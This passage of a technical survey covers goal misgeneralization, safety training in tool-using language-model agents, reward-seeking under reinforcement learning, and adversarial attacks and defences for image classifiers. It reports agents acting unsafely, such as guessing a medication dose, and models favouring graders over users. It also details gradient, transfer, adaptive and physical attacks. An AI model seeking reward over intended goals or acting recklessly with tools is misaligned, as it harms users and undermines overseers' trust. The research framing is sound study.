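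This failure is arguably a specification problem, because designers communicate what they want through the training levels as well as the reward. They put the coin at the end of every level, so the training was consistent with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, and didn't indicate which one they meant. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that expecting an agent to work this out may seem unreasonable. The obvious fix is to add levels with the coin in other places, which gives the agent more information about the goal without changing the learning algorithm.

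For CoinRun, the robustness label still seems right, since the reward function already rewards the right behavior when the coin is moved. The yellow gem case is less clear, because a reward for reaching a yellow gem does not determine whether a yellow star or a red gem is the better substitute. That depends on whether the designers wanted yellow things or gems, and until they decide, the specification is incomplete.

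The label affects where developers look for the fault. They could check CoinRun's reward function line by line and find nothing wrong. To expose the failure, they would have to test the agent on levels where the coin is not at the end.

### Safety training and tools

A similar question arises when developers train a language model to be safe in conversation and then give it tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate, but the model can carry them out in dangerous ways. In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes medicine without giving the amount. A small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, guessed a dose and entered it in the medical record.

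All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested typically acted at the first opportunity without gathering the information they needed. One of the two evaluator models scored them between 1.2 and 1.8 on a safety scale from 0 to 3. Plaut concludes that developers' safety training may not carry over to complex tasks that involve tools.

This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of moving from conversation to tools. Safety training for conversation largely teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and refusing would have been the wrong response to most of these tasks. The models may never have learned to check before acting, in which case they had no such habit to carry over to tool use. GPT-5 scored 2.6 with the same evaluator, so the problem isn't universal.

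Plaut's main experiment asked whether safety learned on tool tasks survives later training on tool tasks. He took four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and trained them with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. Some models trained on safety ($S$), some on helpfulness ($H$), and some on safety followed by helpfulness ($S,H$). He then measured

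$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

on tasks held out of training. If safety training alone gave a score of 2.5 and helpfulness training alone gave 1.5, a model trained on both in sequence would need 2.34 to reach the 84% that Plaut found on average. Across models and settings, persistence ranged from 64% to 105%. The baseline is a model trained only for helpfulness, so the 84% is not a share of the improvement over the original model.

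The early training lasted, as it did in Brown and Young's mazes, but this didn't hold for every goal. When Plaut trained for helpfulness first, only 4 to 11% of the helpfulness gains survived the later safety training. His helpfulness training may have been too weak to change much, which could explain the 84%. Plaut doubts this but hasn't ruled it out.

The two findings are compatible because a model can fail to apply what it learned in conversation when it gets tools, yet retain what it learns directly from using them. The 84% figure gives developers a reason to include tool tasks in safety training, but it doesn't justify trusting training done only in conversation.

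### When variety favours the wrong goal

More varied training levels helped in CoinRun because they separated the coin from the end of the level, but variety may also have a drawback. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with fixed computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

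Suppose a model trains for 1,000 episodes. If they all come from one environment, the model can practice a trick that works only there in all 1,000. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, it can practice each such trick in only 10 episodes, but it can still practice a strategy that works everywhere in all 1,000.

Meinke (2026), one of van der Weij's co-authors, defines reward-seeking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* as actively reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. Meinke distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. A model can seek reward without hacking it, for example by noticing that it could cheat on a programming test, reasoning that a grader would probably catch the cheating, and solving the problem honestly.

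Adding environments cannot separate the goal of earning reward from the intended goal the way moving the coin did. As long as the reward is correct, both goals lead to the same action in every training environment. They lead to different actions only where the reward is wrong or where the model believes that nobody is grading it. If the reward is wrong during training, training favours the model that seeks reward.

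*Physics of RL*, an earlier and simpler model of the same problem, makes the assumptions easier to see. Its equations resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=z(1-z)(r_1-r_0)$$

Here $z$ is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the average rewards with and without such reasoning. The habit of reasoning about reward spreads if $r_1$ is higher than $r_0$. In simulations with many environments, even an initially rare habit could take over if training was diverse enough. This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do.

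Either assumption could fail. One commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety should also favour honest general skills, and if those are good enough, reasoning about the grader only adds effort.

Direct evidence of reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run more often favored what they had been taught their grader wanted over the wishes of users or developers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), LessWrong user vigji tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Both experiments compared models at different stages of reinforcement learning, but testing the prediction about variety would require changing the number of environments while keeping the total amount of training the same.

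## Why do small deliberate changes fool a model?

The failures described so far were unintentional, but someone who wants a model to fail can often succeed with an input that looks just like one the model handles correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found this in image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, and AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled all the altered examples they displayed "ostrich".

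They started from an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label:

$$\min_r\|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values valid. The researchers could solve this problem only approximately, but they found such a change for every image they tried.

One small network classified all of its training digits correctly, but deliberate changes averaging about 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it get every digit wrong. Random noise had far less effect. Noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of the digits.

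### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the difference with a linear model. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of 0.5 or −0.5 and adds up the results. An image scores +2, so the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.88. An attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. The worst choice is to lower every input with a positive weight and raise every input with a negative one, which reduces the score by

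$$1000\times0.5\times0.01=5$$

The score falls to −3 and the probability to 0.05.

If each input instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects mostly cancel. The change in the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of $0.005\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.16. The score would have to change by more than 12 standard deviations for random noise to change the answer.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this result. With $d$ inputs, random noise must be about $\sqrt d$ times as large as the smallest change that alters the answer to have the same effect, provided that the boundary between classes is not too curved. For an ImageNet photograph, that is a factor of about 400. If an attacker can search only a random set of directions spanning 1% of the dimensions, the factor falls to 10. In tests on four networks, the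 changes needed were on average within 10% of the predicted size.

### Limits on a change

A threat model for images usually limits the size of the change $\delta$ in one of two ways:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{or}\qquad\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\varepsilon$$

The $L_\infty$ limit lets the attacker change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. The $L_2$ limit applies to the combined change across all pixels, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. In the linear example, the change has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.01 and an $L_2$ size of 0.32. A common $L_\infty$ limit for small photographs is 8/255, or eight brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

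Both limits only roughly measure whether a changed input looks the same to a person. For example, moving a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large $L_2$ change that nobody would notice.

### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single list of weights that gives the worst direction, but its gradient gives a local estimate. Goodfellow and colleagues used this in the fast gradient sign method:

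$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

The attacker calculates how a tiny increase in each pixel would change the loss. This is the same calculation that developers use in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The attacker then keeps only the sign of each result and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model with two classes, this is the worst change that the $L_\infty$ limit allows.

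With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

One large step can overshoot because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{A(x)}\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

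After each step, the projection $\Pi_{A(x)}$ moves the image to the nearest point in the permitted set $A(x)$. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, it clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the valid range. Under an $L_2$ limit, the attacker usually uses the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its sign. To produce a particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

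### Attacks without the model's weights

Both methods require the gradient, which an outsider usually cannot calculate. But adversarial inputs often transfer, meaning that an input designed to fool one model also fools another. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and send those inputs to the real target.

Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of digit images. The smallest changes that fooled the first network produced an error rate of only 5.9% in the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. Fooling a second network therefore often requires a larger change than fooling the network the change was designed for.

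Keeping a model's weights secret makes attacks harder but does not prevent them, because an attacker can also learn from the model's outputs. If the model returns probabilities, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and recording the effect, though this takes about 150,000 queries for a typical ImageNet input. Evolutionary search can take fewer queries. It tests a group of candidates, generates new ones similar to the most successful, and repeats. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used such a search to create images on which two classifiers disagreed, without using either classifier's gradients.

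### Are neural networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because their parts behave almost linearly, so small changes can add up as they do in the linear example. Developers use such parts because they are easier to train. Before 2014, researchers had suspected that extreme non-linearity made networks vulnerable.

The success of a one-step attack supports the linear explanation, but networks are not linear all the way to the adversarial image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the original image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions of the network, and that the network was less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the one-step attack caused error rates of 63–69% on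 ImageNet whether it moved each pixel by 2 brightness levels or by 32. If the network were linear, a step 16 times as large would have had 16 times the effect on the scores. These results rule out the strict version of the explanation, but a looser version could still hold, because a function made of many short linear pieces can be nearly straight overall.

Linearity also can't be the whole cause. The attack in the 1,000-input calculation works because the original score was only +2. If each input had contributed 0.02 towards the correct answer, the score would have been +20 and the attack would have left it at +15. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gives a similar case in which each image has 3,072 values, either all close to −1 (black) or all close to +1 (white). A linear classifier can tell the black images from the white ones even if an attacker changes every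 value by up to 0.9. A fuller explanation has to include why real classifiers rely on evidence that a small change can overturn.

### Does high-dimensional space make attacks inevitable?

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proposed that the cause might be geometry. On a sphere with many dimensions, most points lie close to any region that covers a reasonable share of the surface. Even a fairly small region of errors can therefore be close to most correctly classified points.

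A later theorem by Shafahi and colleagues covers images whose $n$ values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier assigns a class less than half of all possible images, and the probability density of that class never exceeds $U$. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within an $L_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of a different answer, with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

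If the class is spread evenly over all possible images, then $U=1$, and $\varepsilon=1$ gives a probability of 99.3%. In an image with 150,000 values, that distance is about 0.0026 per value, less than one brightness step.

Photographs are spread very unevenly through the space of possible images. Almost every random combination of pixels looks like static, so the photographs of any one class fill a tiny part of the space. This makes $U$ enormous, and the formula then guarantees nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by scaling the same images to different resolutions. As resolution rose, attacks became easier even though the share of the space that each class occupied shrank exponentially, contrary to what the theorem needs.

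The theory therefore predicted the right trend in a case where its main assumption failed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from how geometry interacts with real data or from the design of the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the geometric result as a warning, and as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

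### Useful patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a useful but non-robust feature satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)]>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

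where $\delta$ is any permitted change. The feature usually points to the correct label, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong one. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs could be such a feature. Unlike the hospital markers in the X-ray study, it would also help on new data collected elsewhere, as long as nobody tampered with it. As with those markers, ordinary training gives a model no reason to avoid the texture.

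To show that such features exist, they ran an experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to another one.
3. Alter the image slightly until the classifier gives it the target label.
4. Store the altered image with that label. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat".
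5. Train a new classifier on these images only, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

The new classifier was 63.3% accurate with random targets and 43.7% accurate with the fixed rule, whereas guessing would score 10%. The second result is more striking because a classifier that had learned from what people can see would have called dogs cats and got almost every test image wrong. The small changes must have contained information that also helps to classify ordinary photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

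This account also explains why attacks transfer between models, since models trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tried five network designs and found that transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that learned most from the mislabelled images.

### Objections to the experiment

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the random-label result is partly misleading, because an attack can also add faint traces of robust features. A linear model that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random-label images. When trained on the fixed-rule images, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so Goh considered that version much stronger evidence.

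In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the altered pixels were needed. He briefly trained a network, collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and paired the unaltered images with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these mistakes reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace concluded that a trained model's wrong labels pass on some of what the model has learned.

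Nakkiran found adversarial inputs from which a new model learns nothing useful. He searched for changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. These attacks worked on the target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the new model's accuracy on correct labels was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary attacks of the same size. This weakens Wallace's explanation, because these labels also matched a trained model's output, but training on them did not reproduce that model's ability to classify. It also shows that some adversarial inputs exploit flaws specific to one network.

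In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. The narrower claim that some do holds up well, although the title of their original paper suggests the broader one. How much each cause matters seems to depend on the size of the change. Crawford and colleagues checked whether successful attacks on one network also affected four others that differed only in their random starting weights. About 40% of successful attacks barely affected the other networks when changes were limited to 3/255, compared with only 0.2% when the limit was 8/255.

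Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that these features were much less useful when networks learned without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of images. They regard the features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that many networks produced for the same image, which removed much of the noise and revealed recognisable shapes, including a frog.

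### Do robust models see as people do?

If models are vulnerable because they use patterns that people ignore, a model that resists small changes might classify images more as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist $L_\infty$ changes of 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, they searched an image generator's output for pictures that the two confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

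On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time. The design forced the classifiers' average to be about 50%, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so whenever one agreed with a person, the other did not. One classifier could still have done much better than the rest, but none did.

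A fairer comparison tested 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the classifiers that resisted attacks better did not tend to agree more with people.

The pictures were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show how often robust models and people disagree about ordinary photographs. The study also didn't include ordinary classifiers for comparison, and earlier research found that robust training makes some aspects of a model's vision more like people's. The result still shows that resisting small changes is not enough to make a model classify pictures as people do. Robust training controls a model's answers only close to its training photographs, and these pictures could be further away.

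### Altered road signs

An attacker with a digital image can set every pixel exactly. A sticker on a road sign has to work from many distances and angles, in different light and through a camera the attacker does not control. Attackers therefore look for a change that works on average over many such conditions $T$:

$$\max_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_T\big[\ell(f(T(x+\delta)),y)\big]$$

The best-known demonstration is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier misread it as a different sign of their choosing in all of their laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. They had full access to the classifier and gave it images already cropped to the sign, whereas a self-driving car has to find the sign first and sees it many times as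 it approaches.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of cars on sale. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but overall success rates were much lower than earlier research had suggested. A likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, even if they fail to detect it in later frames.

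Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 85% of frames, and the car remembers a sign once it detects it. If the car gets 20 independent looks, the chance of hiding the sign in all 20 is $0.85^{20}$, or about 4%. Memory helps the attacker, however, when the goal is to make the car detect a sign that isn't there. An attack that works in only 15% of frames would succeed at least once in 20 looks about 96% of the time. Real frames are not independent, because a sticker that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so memory would make less difference in practice.

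## Which defences have protected image classifiers?

Attacking an image classifier throughout its training has been the most dependable way to protect it, but the protection is incomplete. The most robust classifier on the main public leaderboard still misclassifies about a quarter of small photographs when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to eight brightness steps. Many defences that looked more promising failed as soon as somebody designed an attack for them.

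### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each image instead of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem within a problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing a change $\delta$ from the permitted set $S$, and the developer solves the outer one by choosing the weights $\theta$. For CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, one training step works like this:

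1. Take a small batch of labelled images and move each to a random point within the limit.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run projected gradient descent on each image, with seven steps of 2/255.
3. Calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on the attacked images, using their correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then attack the next batch using the new weights.

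Step 3 treats the worst change as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it kept ending at similar losses. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would rarely find a much higher loss, though the restarts could have missed a rare, much worse change.

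The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack tested. With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% on unaltered images. The attack used in training had to be strong, because networks trained against large one-step changes learned to handle only those changes and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The network also had to be large enough, since small ones trained against the strong attack could end up giving every image the same label.

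### Separating two kinds of error

A classifier can fail under attack because it was wrong about the original image, or because it was right but a permitted change pushes the image across a boundary between classes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote the total error under attack as the sum of the two:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

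If a classifier gets 13% of the originals wrong and an attack overturns its answer on another 41%, its error under attack is 54%. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),f_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term compares the classifier's answer on the original image with the correct label. The second compares the classifier's answers on the attacked and original images. Because this comparison doesn't use the label, developers can also apply it to unlabelled images.

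Developers can set the weight $\beta$ to choose how much clean accuracy to give up in exchange for robustness. With $\beta=0.1$, a fairly small network scored 91.3% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 26.5% under attack. With $\beta=1$ the scores were 87.0% and 44.7%, and with $\beta=5$ they were 81.7% and 50.6%. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 therefore increased robust accuracy by about six points and reduced clean accuracy by about five.

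### Defences that hid the gradient

Suppose a developer rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying an image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and an attacker can't use it to choose which way to change the pixel. But a change of eight brightness levels can still move many pixels to a different multiple of 16 and alter the classifier's answer. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the defence blocks the usual way of finding harmful changes without removing them.

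In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were claimed to resist attackers who knew the network's weights. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. The other two were Mądry's adversarial training and a variant of it.

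The attacks exploited three weaknesses. When a defence $g$ cleans up an image without changing it much, an attacker can run the image through $g$ as usual but treat $g$ as having no effect when calculating the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

In the rounding example, this gives the attacker a useful direction again. When a defence changes the image at random, an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Some defences run a long chain of calculations in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. An attacker can often avoid the chain by describing the image with different variables.

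Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking. One is that a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, and another is that an attack allowed unlimited changes sometimes fails to fool the model. Developers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the signs do not cover every kind of masking, so a defence can pass the checklist and still depend on masking.

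### Detecting or cleaning attacked images

A detector tries to reject attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the search:

$$\max_{x'\in A(x)}\;\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)-\lambda\,d(x')$$

Here $d$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. This is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Testing a detector only on images made to fool the classifier does not test it against adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues included one detection method among the nine defences they examined, and their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5%.

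Purification tries to remove the attacker's change before the classifier receives the image. Two of the nine defences used image generators to move inputs closer to ordinary training images. The attacks reduced the first defence's accuracy to 9% on CIFAR-10 and the second's to 55% on handwritten digits. The second was the defence that Athalye and colleagues only partly broke. They showed that its principle offered no protection, but imperfections in the generator hindered the attack.

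Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it step by step, ideally removing the attack too. Their randomness and long calculations make the gradient hard to compute. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review and testing toolkit, reports that in 2025 Kassis and colleagues found errors in how earlier tests had calculated the gradient. With correct gradients and enough random draws, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies.

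### A common test

By 2020, defences were hard to compare because each paper chose and tuned its own attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer, and the fourth searches at random without using the gradient. A model gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail.

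Using different attacks matters because an attack can fail for trivial reasons. If a developer multiplies all of a network's class scores by 1,000, the network's answers stay the same, but its confidence gets so close to 100% that a computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. One of the two gradient attacks therefore uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. For one CIFAR-10 model, the attack with the usual loss left accuracy at 79.7%, while all four attacks together reduced it to 40.2%.

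Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One classifier of handwritten digits fell from a reported 64.3% to zero. Adversarially trained models lost much less accuracy. Mądry's CIFAR-10 model fell by 3 points to 44.0%, and the main TRADES model from 56.4% to 53.1%.

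Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) turned the test into a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*. It excludes some models, such as those with random outputs, because AutoAttack is less reliable on them. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a September 2026 paper, still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

Any such score is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because an attack that wasn't tried might fool the model on more images. Suppose two attacks each leave a model right on 60 of 100 images, but it is right on only 45 under both. Its robust accuracy is then at most 45%, and a third attack could lower that limit further. Talluri reports that a later attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Developers may also, knowingly or not, select defences that resist AutoAttack's four fixed attacks in particular. Croce and Hein therefore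 proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and RobustBench invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks of their own.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a lower limit, which no future attack can break. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$, show it many noisy copies of an image, and return its most common answer:

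$$g(x)=\arg\max_c P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

The noise added to each pixel value has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A small deliberate change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies slightly, so most of it still overlaps the original distribution and the vote can't change much.

To see how far an attacker can move the image before the vote changes, take two classes, A and B, and suppose $f$ answers A for a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies. The attacker adds a change $\delta$. We know nothing else about $f$, so assume the worst arrangement of its answers. In that arrangement, a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ separates A from B, with all the B answers on the side towards which the attacker is moving. Measured along $\delta$, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve, and the boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from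 the original image, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. After the move, the share of A answers is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

A keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which gives the certified radius:

$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and a top-class probability of at least 0.9, the radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$. A change of size 0.5 reduces A's share from 90% to 61% at worst, which is still a majority. If the probability is at least 0.99, the radius is 1.16. The same formula works with more than two classes, because the other classes together can't get more than $1-p_A$ of the votes.

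Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph and left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. They also had to train the classifier on noisy images, because ordinary training data contains nothing like a heavily noisy photograph.

On ImageNet, randomized smoothing certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. The larger radius needed more noise, which lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 67% to 44%.

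The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same under $L_2$ changes within the radius, and that answer may be wrong. An $L_2$ change of 0.64, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet photograph, moves each value by less than half a brightness step, so the certified radius is far too small to cover the usual $L_\infty$ attacks. The program also declines to answer when the vote is close, so an attacker can make it useless by finding a change that splits the noisy copies almost evenly.

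### What robustness costs

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean and robust accuracy but don't compare them with an ordinary classifier's accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 RobustBench models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. The table gives average losses of clean accuracy in percentage points.

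| Test | Robust models | Loss against best ordinary model | Loss against same or similar design | Loss against exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

It is fairer to compare a robust model with an ordinary model of the same design than with the best ordinary model, which may have a better architecture and far more training data. The best model's lead therefore isn't all due to the robust model's adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 under the $L_\infty$ limit, matching the designs removes more than a third of the apparent loss.

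Bunzel matched 184 of the models with a counterpart, but 94 of those counterparts only resemble the robust model's design. The last column leaves out those 94, which makes little difference on CIFAR-10 but reduces the loss on CIFAR-100 by 3.5 points. The ordinary scores also come from different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust models in the two largest groups used extra data. The averages include weak early models, and the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

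### Is the cost unavoidable?

Zhang and colleagues gave an example in which no classifier can have both the lowest error rate on unaltered points and the lowest error rate under attack. It divides a line into stripes of width $\varepsilon$, labelled "cat" and "dog" in turn, and lets an attacker move any point by up to $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no errors on unaltered points, but the attacker can make it wrong every time by pushing points into a neighbouring stripe. Always answering "dog" gives an error rate of one half, which no attack can increase.

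Photographs don't seem to be arranged like this. Changing pixels by eight brightness steps rarely turns a cat into something people would call a dog, and wherever it can't, a classifier that always gave the correct label would be both accurate and robust. Such a classifier is hard to learn in practice, because ordinary classifiers gain accuracy from the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues identified, and a robust classifier can't use them.

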